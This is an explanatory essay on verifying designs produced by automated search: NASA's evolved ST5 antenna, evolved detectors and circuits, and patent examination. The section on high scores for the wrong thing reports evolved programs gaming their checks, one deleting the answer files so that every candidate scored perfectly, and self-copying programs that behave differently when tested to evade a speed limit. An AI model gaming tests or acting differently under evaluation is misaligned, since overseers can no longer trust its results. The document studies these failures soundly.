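The requirements changed while the first evolved antenna was going through flight qualification. ST5 was meant to share a rocket to an elliptical orbit reaching about 35,000 km above the Earth, but no suitable launch became available. NASA gave the mission its own small rocket, which could only put the satellites into a much lower orbit. They would pass over the poles at heights between 300 and 4,500 km.

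*Space Technology 5* (Carlisle, Webb and Slavin, 2004) explains why this caused trouble for the helix. The ground station with the best view of the new orbit was McMurdo in Antarctica. Its dish was 10 metres wide, while those in the original plan were 34 metres wide, so it had less than a tenth of their collecting area. The helix had a sharp dip in gain along its axis and would not have performed acceptably with the smaller dish.

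The mission added a requirement for at least −5 decibels within 40° of the axis. This is only about a third of the signal that an even spread in all directions would give, but the four-armed antennas couldn't manage it. Such an antenna looks the same after a 90° turn, so the field it sends straight along its axis must stay the same too. But that field is perpendicular to the axis, so the turn would change its direction. The field must therefore be zero. The engineers knew from the symmetry that no four-armed shape could avoid this, so they switched to a single arm. They also ruled out branches, which had been difficult to make precisely.

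Linden, Hornby and colleagues rewrote the fitness function so that each angle from the axis had its own target gain, minimum gain and weight. At 60°, the target was 2 decibels and the minimum was 0. A candidate with a gain of 1 decibel there got a penalty of 1, while a candidate with −1 decibel got a penalty of 5, because each decibel below the minimum counted three times. At the receiving frequency, shortfalls at 60° had ten times the weight of shortfalls at 20°. A further penalty favoured antennas with similar gain all the way round, because the satellites would be spinning.

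Within a month the group had evolved new designs and built prototypes. According to NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, engineers built and tested two, and the mission approved one, ST5-33-142-7, for flight. Carlisle and colleagues compare it to a small tree made from a bent paper clip. Chamber tests at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center confirmed that it met the revised requirements.

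NASA originally planned to fly the evolved antenna as a backup on one or two satellites, with 1% to 10% of the helix's power. Because the flight versions hadn't been built yet and the group could redesign them quickly, the project put one on every satellite and gave it as much power as the helix.

Linden and colleagues also compared pairs of antennas on a model of the satellite. Efficiency was 38% with two helices, 80% with one helix and one evolved antenna, and 93% with two evolved antennas. The helix needed a circuit to feed its four wires correctly, while the evolved antenna connected directly to the cable. Each satellite flew with one antenna of each kind, so the 80% figure is the relevant one. However, the group's published measured curves for a mixed pair came from a different evolved design.

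The satellites then went through tests of vibration, shock, temperature in a vacuum, and electrical interference. These covered risks that the simulator did not model. For example, the launch could bend an antenna and make it useless, because its performance depends on its exact shape.

The satellites launched on 22 March 2006 and operated for their planned 90 days. The evolved antenna faced north, which is towards the ground when a satellite is over Antarctica. Carlisle and Webb write in *Space Technology 5* that the evolved antennas were used extensively and "performed very well".

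### Why these checks were good enough

Success in orbit would be weak evidence on its own. If all three antennas work, an observer can rule out only failure rates above 63% at 95% confidence. A working radio link shows only that the signal was strong enough, and a link with plenty of spare power can work even if an antenna falls well short of its specification. Most of the evidence came from measurements on the ground and the physics used to predict from them how the antennas would perform in space.

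A few curves describe nearly everything a wire antenna does. It has no memory, and doubling the input signal doubles the field, so once engineers have measured its gain in one direction at one frequency, the result holds for every message the satellite sends. Unlike a digital circuit, the antenna doesn't have a vast number of input patterns to check.

The group could also reasonably expect few sharp changes in gain between the directions it measured, because the antenna had to fit in a space about four wavelengths across, and the gain of an antenna that small changes gradually with direction. The satellite's body was 13 to 15 wavelengths wide and could make the gain vary over smaller angles, so it made sense to measure the antennas on a full-size model of the satellite as well.

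Physicists have known the laws that govern radio waves since the nineteenth century, and the antennas only had to work at two frequencies, in a planned orbit, for three months.

The search could have produced a bad antenna by exploiting an error in the simulator, NEC4, even without any intent to deceive. Testing in the chamber protected well against this because the search had adapted tens of thousands of candidates to NEC4 but never received the chamber's readings. If the group had built thousands of antennas and kept whichever measured best in the chamber, it would have favoured antennas that benefited from the chamber's faults too.

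A second NASA project, for a planned communications satellite, made this separation more elaborate. Linden and colleagues ran about 150 searches and refined the results in two further stages, using up to 25 million simulations in all. Of the 23 finalists, one exceeded the specification. These less demanding simulations had done most of the sorting, so the group had to run the more demanding checks on only one design. They checked it with a more accurate simulator, made small adjustments, then built and tested it. The measurements were largely consistent with the simulation.

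Nobody needed to explain why the bent wire radiated so well, because the group's engineers understood radio waves and knew how to measure an antenna. According to Lohn and colleagues, expert designers would probably not have produced its shape. Reading the program that drew ST5-3-10 would not have helped much to explain the shape, since the code contained runs of up to a dozen turns where two would have been enough. The engineers could not tell by looking at the wire what moving one bend would do, but they could simulate it. When the orbit changed, they ran the search again instead of reasoning from the old shape. They did need to understand why four arms could never work, because otherwise they might have spent the month searching among shapes that were bound to fail.

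### Chips and circuit boards

A wire antenna is cheap to build and quick to measure. Engineers now also use search to design radio circuits, which carry the signal in flat patterns of metal and can be much more expensive.

*Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) describes a search for amplifier designs in which a second transistor helps the first when the signal is strong. The search designs the piece of metal that combines the two transistors' outputs. Each layout is a square 15 × 15 grid whose cells are either filled with metal or left empty, so there are 2^225 possible layouts, or about 5 × 10^67. Fully simulating every candidate would be slow, so the designers simulated about 75,000 layouts and trained a neural network to predict the behaviour of others in under a millisecond. An evolutionary search then used these predictions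 to score its candidates.

This makes the search fast but adds another possible source of error. The simulator approximates the physics, and the network approximates the simulator after being trained on a tiny share of the layouts. Designers can catch layouts that the network scores too highly by running the winners through the full simulator, and can catch the simulator's errors by building and measuring the circuit. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) reports such a measurement for a related amplifier, whose output stayed within 0.3 decibels of 44 dBm, or about 25 watts, across its frequency range.

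The combiner in the first of these studies is 27 mm wide, and a workshop can make another if the first works poorly. Chips are harder to replace. *K-TRAIL* (2026), on simulator-guided design of radio circuits, cites power amplifiers for 30 to 120 GHz that Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues presented in 2025, and a 2026 conference paper on receiving amplifiers whose style the designer can set anywhere from classical to "non-intuitive". *TACS-RF* (2026), on AI agents that use circuit-design tools, cites work that Chenna and Hashemi published in May 2026 on amplifiers with pixel layouts spread over several layers of metal.

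An amplifier is also harder to check than a wire. Its behaviour depends on signal strength and transistor temperature, so engineers have to measure it over a range of powers and temperatures as well as frequencies. A factory usually takes months to return a finished chip, and nobody can rearrange the chip's metal after that.

The choice between classical and non-intuitive layouts therefore has practical consequences. If a chip with a familiar layout misses its target, an engineer can often work out which part is responsible and change only that part. With a layout that nobody can read, the engineer may have to correct the simulation, search again and pay for another chip. Chips that pass the same measurements are equally well checked, whether or not anyone can read their layouts, so the extra work and expense fall mainly on designs that fail.

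### Detectors that nobody can build as a test

Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space produced by events such as black hole collisions. The LIGO observatories detect them by bouncing laser light along two 4-kilometre arms and looking for minute differences between the arms. Nobody can build an observatory this large just to test a layout.

Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used simulations to search for better detector layouts. They started with a grid of mirrors and beam splitters that could represent a huge variety of detectors, depending on the values of up to several hundred parameters. A program repeatedly adjusted these values to improve sensitivity and removed parts that had no effect. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it had found at least 50 layouts that beat Voyager, a proposed successor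 to the current LIGO detectors. To make the comparison fair, the researchers first tuned Voyager's own parameters for each range of frequencies. In the four main ranges, the best layouts were between 2.2 and 5.3 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager at the frequency where the improvement was greatest.

Some detector designs also scored well only because of gaps in the checks. When the researchers tested fewer than 100 frequencies, the program produced detectors with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies, so they scored each detector at 100. Light bouncing many times between mirrors can produce such narrow peaks, but the signal strength of an antenna a few wavelengths across cannot vary so sharply between neighbouring directions.

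The main comparisons also left out thermal noise, the jitter caused by heat in the mirrors' coatings. When the researchers later calculated it for the designs they had simplified for study, those with short, light cavities had far too much. They raised the minimum distance between mirrors from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again. They could make this correction without building anything because they knew how to calculate thermal noise. An effect that nobody had thought to calculate would have stayed in the design. For the antenna, the chamber tests were meant to expose such effects.

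Krenn and colleagues made up for some of this by working out how three of the designs function. In most of the layouts they examined, two lasers feed the arms from the far ends, whereas LIGO sends a single beam in through the middle. Once they understood this arrangement, they saw two things that the sensitivity score did not show. The two lasers would have to be kept in step with a precision that may be beyond current technology, and splitting the light of one laser and steering it to both ends would avoid the problem.

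The design for detecting exploding stars includes a 17-metre cavity between mirrors that weigh only 10 grams, light enough for the laser beam to push them. The researchers suspected that this push strengthened the signal. To test this, they simulated the detector again with infinitely heavy mirrors. Comparing the two runs showed that the push amplified the signal about a thousandfold and the noise only slightly.

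Both runs used the same simulator, so any mistake in how it models the mirrors would affect both. But the explanation shows which part of the detector is worth building. A laboratory could set up a cavity with 10-gram mirrors and measure whether it amplifies a signal, for a tiny fraction of the price of an observatory. An experimenter would not know which part to build first in a layout that nobody has explained.

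## An evolved circuit that worked before anyone could explain it

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, ran an evolutionary search that tested every candidate circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulator, and bred from those that measured best. NASA's antenna designers later did not use their physical measurements in the search. Thompson's method avoided simulator errors, but it could favour circuits that depended on peculiarities of the one chip he was using.

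### A hundred cells and no clock

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small cells. A computer sets what each cell does, and which neighbours it takes input from, by loading bits into the chip's memory, so the same chip can quickly become a different circuit. Engineers normally use FPGAs for digital logic, where every signal counts as either 0 or 1. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a search confined to a 10 × 10 corner of a 64 × 64 grid. Each cell took 18 bits to configure, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. There are about 10^542 such strings.

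The circuit had to distinguish square-wave tones of 1 kHz and 10 kHz by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the input with a clock (a steady train of pulses) or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson supplied neither. Each cell reacts in under 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the input lasts 100,000 nanoseconds at 10 kHz and 1,000,000 at 1 kHz. Many people thought a hundred such cells could not do the job unaided.

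To score a candidate, Thompson's equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage over each burst. The fitness function was

fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

with k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973. The bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so a circuit could give the high output for either tone. The constants differ by about 0.7% for a practical reason. A plain connection from input to output gave slightly different readings for the two tones. When Thompson set both constants to 1, that meaningless difference was enough to trap the search at circuits that did nothing else, so he chose values that gave such a connection a score of zero. He had also tried a measure that recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical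 1. It failed because it gave no credit for small improvements.

The search began with 50 random strings. Each new generation kept the best one unchanged and bred 49 others, with the best candidate expected to have twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. Crossover happened with probability 0.7, at a single point in the string, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 of the 1,800 bits.

### Five thousand generations

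The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best one mostly copied its input to its output, with a ripple on top that was too fast to be digital switching. At generation 650 the output stayed high for the 1 kHz tone, apart from occasional drops, but still copied the 10 kHz tone. By generation 1,400 it was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with very strange waveforms.

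Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*, a popular retelling, gives the circuit a success rate above 50% at this stage, but Thompson did not count successes. His score rose with the difference in average voltage, so a circuit that was often wrong could still be a useful parent.

The behaviour gradually improved, though Thompson says the waveforms at generation 2,550 would still look absurd to a digital designer. By generation 2,800 the two outputs had swapped, and the only visible fault was a rapid flicker during the 10 kHz tone. The last rare spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000 but saw no further change. Testing about 250,000 candidates at five seconds each took two to three weeks, during which he worked on a different project.

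His circuit now switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts as soon as the tone changed, but he had no idea how it did so.

### Which cells mattered

Thompson started by tracing every path through the circuit to the output. About half of the cells and wires lay on no such path. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and measured the circuit's fitness again, using a longer test than the search had used. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell fixed and tried another.

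This procedure also had a flaw, because it could miss small effects. Fixing some of the cells in one corner did harm too slight for the measurements to detect, but fixing all of them did noticeable damage. Thompson had to judge those cells by watching an oscilloscope for stray spikes, several minutes at a time.

He could not hold the last 32 cells at a constant value without making the circuit worse. A few had no path to the output. He suggested that these affected their neighbours through the chip's power wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

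These cells have become the best-known part of the story, and retellings have exaggerated it. Thompson did not cut the power to any cell, although in one common version the circuit has 37 gates and stops working if five that are cut off from the rest lose power. Holding the output of one of the unconnected cells in the top-left corner constant only added a few unwanted pulses or slightly delayed the circuit's output. Doing the same to a cell at the bottom right badly disrupted the circuit, although that cell's output went nowhere. However, two working connections ran across the cell, so it was not isolated from the rest of the circuit.

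### Another corner, another temperature

Thompson next loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's fitness fell by about 7%, roughly as if the average gap between its two outputs had shrunk from 5 volts to 4.65. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position. After 100 more generations, or about seven hours of testing, the search recovered perfect performance there. The circuit also did worse on other chips of the same type.

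Layzell (1998) says in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* that the circuit "failed to work" in a new place. Whether a 7% loss counts as failure depends on the use. A person watching a meter would still know which tone was playing, but a computer reading the output as data would get errors.

To test the effect of temperature, Thompson heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At its usual 31 °C, the circuit's output was a steady 5 volts for tones above 4.5 kHz and 0 volts for tones below 1.6 kHz. Its two target tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, were well outside the range in between. Heating and cooling shifted that range because the circuit's only time reference was the behaviour of its own components, which changes with temperature. At 43 °C the output dropped to 0 volts for a small part of the 10 kHz tone, and at 23.5 °C it jumped to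 5 volts for a small part of the 1 kHz tone.

The circuit worked perfectly over a range of 10 degrees, the same range that the chip had gone through during the run. That is narrow compared with most commercial chips, which Layzell says work over a range of about 60 degrees either way. A commenter on Hackaday's *On not designing circuits with evolutionary algorithms* (2012) wrongly wrote that a change of one degree throws the circuit off.

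Thompson's tests were sound evidence that one corner of one chip could tell two tones apart in one laboratory. They covered almost all the inputs, since the task involved only two tones. But all 250,000 tests used the same corner of the same chip, so they provided no evidence about how the circuit would work on another chip or in a colder room.

Designers of digital circuits avoid this problem by restricting how their circuits work. As Gordon and Bentley explain in *On Evolvable Hardware*, they let every voltage settle to a clear 0 or 1 before another part of the circuit uses it, usually by means of a clock. The manufacturer guarantees that any chip of that type will then behave like the logic diagram within stated limits of temperature and supply voltage, so a design that works as logic works on all of them. The guarantee did not apply to Thompson's circuit because he had deliberately left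 out these restrictions to let the search use everything the silicon could do.

### What the later analysis explained

Thompson and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, later tried to work out the mechanism. They first drew the circuit as if its cells were ordinary logic gates. The diagram contained several loops, in which a signal feeds back to the gate it came from. When the input went high, all but one of these loops broke, and every gate in them settled at a fixed value within 20 nanoseconds. The remaining loop only held the output steady.

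They then sent in single pulses. The output changed only after a pulse ended, and reached the correct level for the pulse's length within 200 nanoseconds. The input stays high for 500 microseconds in each cycle of a 1 kHz tone, and for 50 microseconds in each cycle of a 10 kHz tone. The circuit was somehow responding to the length of a pulse, even though nothing in it appeared to happen during the pulse.

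Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to the chip's pins one at a time and found no activity. They also built a small detector on the chip for pulses too brief to observe from outside, and it detected none. A computer simulation of the circuit could not tell the tones apart, and neither could a copy they built from separate chips.

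The researchers found a clue in the earliest ancestor of the circuit that responded to frequency. After each pulse, it began to oscillate at one of two speeds, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower speed, although the two had identical logic diagrams. In the final circuit, one group of cells still started to oscillate in one of two ways when a pulse ended. The other cells turned the first 100 nanoseconds of that oscillation into a steady high or low output, and the researchers could reproduce this conversion in simulation.

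It also accounted for the unconnected cells. All of them were on or next to the paths carrying signals out of the oscillating group, and the circuit was very sensitive to delays on those paths. When Thompson and Layzell varied the delays in simulation, the effects resembled those of interfering with the cells.

The researchers never found out how the length of a pulse affects the way the oscillation starts. They ruled out leftover activity in the circuit and heating of the chip by its own current. They guessed that a tiny electrical charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere during the pulse.

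Even a partial explanation provided evidence against a kind of failure that testing would probably miss. Some circuits with loops behave normally for a long time and then change abruptly, and a five-second test is very unlikely to catch this. Thompson and Layzell concluded that such a failure was highly unlikely here because every high half-cycle forced the logic back to the same state. The argument is sound for the logic, but some unidentified physical quantity carries information about the pulse through that reset. Without knowing what it is, nobody can say how it will behave as the chip ages.

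### Breeding for more than one chip

To broaden the test's narrow coverage, Thompson proposed in his original paper that each candidate be scored on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips would run in parallel, so the search would take no longer.

He later tried this with five chips. Gordon and Bentley report that he listed the conditions that affected the circuit: temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture, packaging, electrical surroundings, the load on the output, and position on the chip. He called their permitted range the operational envelope. He then took the final population of the tone experiment and continued the search on the five chips, each kept at the limits of the envelope. Some robustness evolved in four of the five cases.

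This was an improvement on one chip in one room, but it still covered few of the possible combinations of conditions. If each of the seven conditions had only two extremes, there would be 128 combinations, and five chips can represent at most five of them. Even if a finished circuit worked on five chips drawn at random, that would rule out only failure rates above 45%, at 95% confidence. Thompson's five chips provide weaker evidence, because the search had selected circuits for working on those same chips.

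Varying the test conditions does not always produce a general design. Gordon and Bentley describe attempts by Miller and Thomson to evolve a circuit that multiplies two 3-bit numbers and so has only 64 possible inputs. When Miller and Thomson scored candidates on a sample of the inputs, the search did not find a circuit that worked on all of them, even when they drew a new sample in every generation.

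Robustness can also require more components. Layzell gives the example of a common transistor, the BC109, whose current gain can be anywhere from 200 to 800. An engineer who has measured one of these transistors can build an amplifier around it with two resistors, but the amplifier will fail if somebody replaces the transistor. A version that works with any BC109 needs about four times as many external components. Thompson's circuit was remarkably small, and this may be partly because it didn't have to work anywhere else.

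Another approach is to let the circuit change with its surroundings. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes electronics for space missions that would resume the evolutionary search when extreme heat or cold degrades a circuit. Designers would not have to anticipate every temperature, but the spacecraft would have to test the circuits itself, without a person there to check their output on an oscilloscope.

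### The same weakness on modern chips

Thompson's type of chip went out of production soon after his experiments, and manufacturers stopped publishing what each configuration bit did. Such experiments became practical again when enthusiasts decoded the configuration format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used this chip to repeat another of Thompson's early tasks, evolving a circuit that produces pulses at a chosen rate.

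They first loaded an oscillator they had designed by hand onto four chips of the same model. It ran on all four, at frequencies between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. They then tried their evolved oscillator on three chips that had played no part in the search. Two produced no output, and the third ran at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency from its target. On the original chip, heating the evolved circuit to 62 °C raised its frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the circuit gave no output until it warmed up several minutes later. In both cases it worked as before once it returned to its normal temperature.

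The evolved circuit also exposed a weakness in the scoring method. The equipment counted how many times the voltage rose past 2 volts in one second and compared the total with the target. An oscilloscope showed a steady high voltage with dips at irregular intervals. The number of dips was about right, so the circuit scored well, but it was a poor oscillator.

Whitley and colleagues were still working on a replication of the tone circuit when they published these results.

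### An oscillator that was partly a radio

Layzell built a board on which a computer could connect transistors in any arrangement through electronic switches. He used it to evolve oscillators from ten transistors, with a target frequency of 25 kHz. Bird and Layzell explain in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so a score based on oscillation alone gave the search nothing to start from. Layzell therefore also rewarded circuits for the strength of their output, even if it was only noise.

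Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. But an oscilloscope showed that some high-scoring circuits were producing a weak signal whose frequency jumped about, rather than a steady oscillation. They were amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, and the waves were steady enough during each two-millisecond test to earn a good score. Copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

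Any length of metal picks up some radio energy, and Layzell's fitness function rewarded circuits that amplified whatever they picked up. The circuits did not tune in to a station or decode anything, so the Boing Boing headline *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) makes this sound more mysterious than it was. The surprise is that nobody had thought of the room's other computers as part of the experiment.

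Other circuits on the board depended on their surroundings in ways that were discovered only by accident. Some stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope, because it had been their path to ground. Some of the genuine oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after Layzell reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but not if he set the switches in a different order. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type could change an oscillator's frequency by 30%.

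### High scores for the wrong thing

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of similar surprises from researchers who use evolutionary search. In many of them, the score omitted something the researcher took for granted.

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving new versions and scoring each by the tests it passes. In one experiment, the scoring program compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once. The researchers read the winning programs and saw that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and with no answers to compare against, the scoring program gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

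Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that stood still. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground. Some creatures now scored almost ten times better. When he watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled over head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

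In both cases, an implausibly good score gave people a reason to look, and one look was enough to find the problem. The same happened with a simulated aircraft brake that scored nearly perfectly almost immediately, because very large forces made a number in the simulator overflow to zero. Such a collection can include only the failures that somebody noticed. A repaired sorting program that mishandled only lists with repeated entries might pass every test with an unremarkable score, and nobody would have a reason to read its code.

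The organisms in Charles Ofria's experiment were harder to check because they behaved differently during the test. They were small self-copying programs, and Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise.

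Ofria eventually realised that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Mutants that stopped copying when they received those inputs passed the test, then copied themselves quickly once back in the main population. He changed the test inputs to match the random ones in the main environment, but copying speeds still crept up. Performing certain tasks sped up a program's copying, and some programs now performed those tasks only part of the time. A mutant that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and its descendants could still be fast afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking how fast each organism copied itself in the main population and deleting any that outpaced its ancestors.

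## How patent examiners judge inventions they did not make

Patent examiners decide whether other people's inventions qualify for a patent, which lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling the invention, usually for 20 years from the application date. They read the application, search for earlier documents and compare them with the invention, normally without building or measuring anything. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) receives between 300,000 and 500,000 applications a year.

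### Four tests

A patent application describes the invention and lists claims, which define what the owner could stop others from doing. Examiners check that the claimed invention is new, meaning that no single earlier patent or publication covers it. It must also be non-obvious, meaning that a person with ordinary skill in the field could not easily have reached it by adapting or combining earlier work. It must be useful, which rules out inventions that cannot work. The description must enable a skilled person to make and use the invention without undue experimentation.

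Examiners judge novelty and obviousness by searching earlier documents, known as prior art. A search can disprove novelty but cannot fully confirm it, because an invention is novel only if no earlier document describes it. Examiners can judge utility (whether the invention works) and enablement (whether a reader could reproduce it) without searching the prior art.

Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, collected the outcomes of 1.4 million US applications that examiners had finished with by July 2012. The table gives the share of applications that received each kind of objection at least once.

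| Objection | What the examiner compares | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Not new | The claim with one earlier document | 56% |
| Obvious | The claim with several earlier documents, or with what skilled people already know | 72% |
| Not useful, or not something that patents can cover | The claim with accepted science and the law | 10% |
| Inadequate description | The text with what a skilled reader would need | 36% |

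Many applications received more than one objection, and 68% of all applications ended in a patent. The 10% figure includes refusals of things patents cannot cover, such as abstract ideas, so objections that an invention would not work were even rarer.

### An antenna at the patent office

Suppose an engineer applies for a patent on a bent-wire antenna like the ones that flew on NASA's ST5 satellites. The claim covers an antenna made of a single wire, bent at listed positions, with a gain of at least 0 decibels between 40° and 80° from its axis. A supervisor assigns the application, usually at random, to one of the eight to fifteen examiners in the group for that technology.

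The examiner first decides what the claim covers, giving its words the broadest meaning that a skilled reader could reasonably accept. The examiner then searches earlier work and might find one paper about a wire with different bends and another about moving the bends to improve gain. Neither paper describes the whole antenna, so the claim counts as new. To refuse it as obvious, the examiner would have to explain why a skilled engineer would have combined the two papers and arrived at this shape. That usually takes longer than citing one document that describes the whole invention. It may be especially hard with an evolved shape, because engineers might have had no reason to try it.

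The examiner next asks whether the antenna can work. Seymore (2011) explains in *Patently Impossible* that examiners must start by presuming the applicant's statements are true. Bent wires do radiate, so the examiner has no reason to doubt this applicant. The examiner also cannot insist on knowing why the shape works, because US courts have held that inventors need not know this themselves. The antenna can be crude, achieve only some of its aims or be worse than existing antennas, because an invention fails this test only if it is "totally incapable of achieving a useful result".

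The description must also enable others to make the antenna. If it gives the length and direction of every piece of wire, a workshop can build the antenna.

The examiner then writes to the applicant, accepting or rejecting the claims. The applicant can argue for rejected claims or amend them, and the examiner then allows the patent or issues a final rejection. Nobody has measured the antenna, so the examiner would have little chance of noticing if the gain figures came from a faulty simulation.

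Thompson's tone-detecting circuit would be a harder case, because it got worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip. Under *Sufficiency of disclosure*, part of the European Patent Office's (EPO) 2025 guidelines for examiners, a description is inadequate if readers who follow it get unrepeatable results, or need a research programme of trial and error with little chance of success. A manufacturing process that reliably produces good items along with some faulty ones is acceptable if people can easily pick out the good ones without damaging them. An applicant who showed that a steady share of chips ran the circuit properly might therefore satisfy the EPO, since testing a chip with two tones takes only seconds. But an examiner who read only the application would probably not know about the other chips unless the applicant mentioned them.

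### When an examiner can ask for proof

Examiners can challenge an invention's usefulness when a skilled person would have reason to doubt that it works. According to Seymore, they must support the doubt with evidence, which can come from journals, less formal publications, related technologies or logic. An appeal to common knowledge is usually too weak if the applicant contests it. The applicant can attack the examiner's evidence or answer it with further evidence, such as test data or sworn statements from experts.

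The standard example is the perpetual-motion machine, which would do work forever without any source of power. This contradicts the laws of thermodynamics, so an examiner can cite a physics textbook to reject the application. The USPTO can ask for a working model of any invention, but ordinarily does so only for perpetual-motion claims. In the 1980s Joseph Newman went to court after the office refused to patent his machine, which supposedly put out more energy than it took in. The National Bureau of Standards tested the machine and found that it put out less power than it took in, and the courts upheld the refusal.

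Newman's claim was unusually easy to test because engineers could compare the power going into his device with the power coming out without understanding how it worked. Testing a claim that a drug slows Alzheimer's disease would take years and hundreds of patients, and no law of physics rules out such a claim in advance.

Examiners can also be too sceptical. Seymore argues that they and the courts tend to distrust fields with a poor record of success, and that they kept refusing patents for some seemingly impossible inventions, such as treatments for baldness and cancer, long after these had become possible. The test of credibility depends on what skilled people would believe, and they can be wrong for a long time. Other scientists took more than thirty years to accept findings that the geneticist Barbara McClintock published in 1951. Seymore would drop the test and have examiners look harder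 at whether people could make and use the invention from its description.

### Nineteen hours per application

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that a US examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application, including reading it, searching, comparing the documents, writing a rejection, answering the applicant's arguments and often interviewing the applicant's lawyer. If the examiner cannot give a reason to refuse the application, the office has to grant the patent. An examiner who runs out of time therefore lets the application through, whereas NASA would almost certainly not have flown an untested antenna.

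Frakes and Wasserman tested whether examiners grant more patents when they have less time. Examiners get fewer hours per application each time they move up a pay grade, so the researchers compared the decisions of about 9,000 examiners, each before and after promotion. This rules out the possibility that any rise in grants comes from the office promoting people who were more lenient all along. Easier applications are also an unlikely explanation, because supervisors assign most applications at random.

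The table shows the hours in one of the simplest fields and one of the most complex, followed by how much the grant rate rises from GS-7, the lowest grade studied. The last column adjusts for years of experience.

| Pay grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate (percentage points) | Rise, allowing for experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
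| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, with some power to sign decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the grant rate rises by 9 to 19 percentage points between examiner pay grades GS-7 and GS-14, depending on the method of calculation. They also estimate that the overall grant rate would fall by about 14 points if every examiner had as much time as those at GS-7.

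Shortage of time is a better explanation than lighter supervision for examiners' leniency after promotion. Examiners do gain the right to sign some or all decisions alone at the two highest steps in the table, but grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which bring no such right. Obviousness objections, which take the most time, fell more than any other kind, while objections about usefulness or subject matter did not fall at all. The grant rate also tended to jump on promotion and then drift down. By examiners' ninth year at GS-14, their grant rate was about 7 percentage points lower than when they arrived. Supervisors are unlikely to relax their checks at each promotion and then slowly tighten them again.

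The evidence that the extra patents were weaker is less consistent. Owners must pay fees to keep a patent in force, so a lapse suggests that they no longer thought it worth the money. Owners were 22 percentage points less likely to renew a patent after four years if the examiner had granted it at GS-14 instead of GS-7, and 42 points less likely after eight years. The 42-point drop is too large for the extra patents to explain. Frakes and Wasserman's figures imply a grant rate of about 54% at GS-7 and 73% at GS-14, so about a quarter of the patents granted at GS-14 would be extra. If owners had abandoned all of these, the renewal rate would have fallen by at most 26 points. Other measures are also mixed. Citations by later patents rose with early promotions, then fell to about the GS-7 level.

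Frakes and Wasserman did not show that any of the extra patents was legally invalid. They assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, and nobody has a list of correct decisions to test that assumption against.

Doubling the average time examiners spend on an application would add 19 hours for each of 300,000 to 500,000 applications, or 5.7 to 9.5 million hours a year. If an hour cost the office $100, the extra time would cost $570 million to $950 million. The savings would come mainly from avoided disputes. By one 2013 estimate, a substantial patent case that goes to trial costs a median of $5.5 million, so avoiding about 100 to 170 of them a year would cover the extra time.

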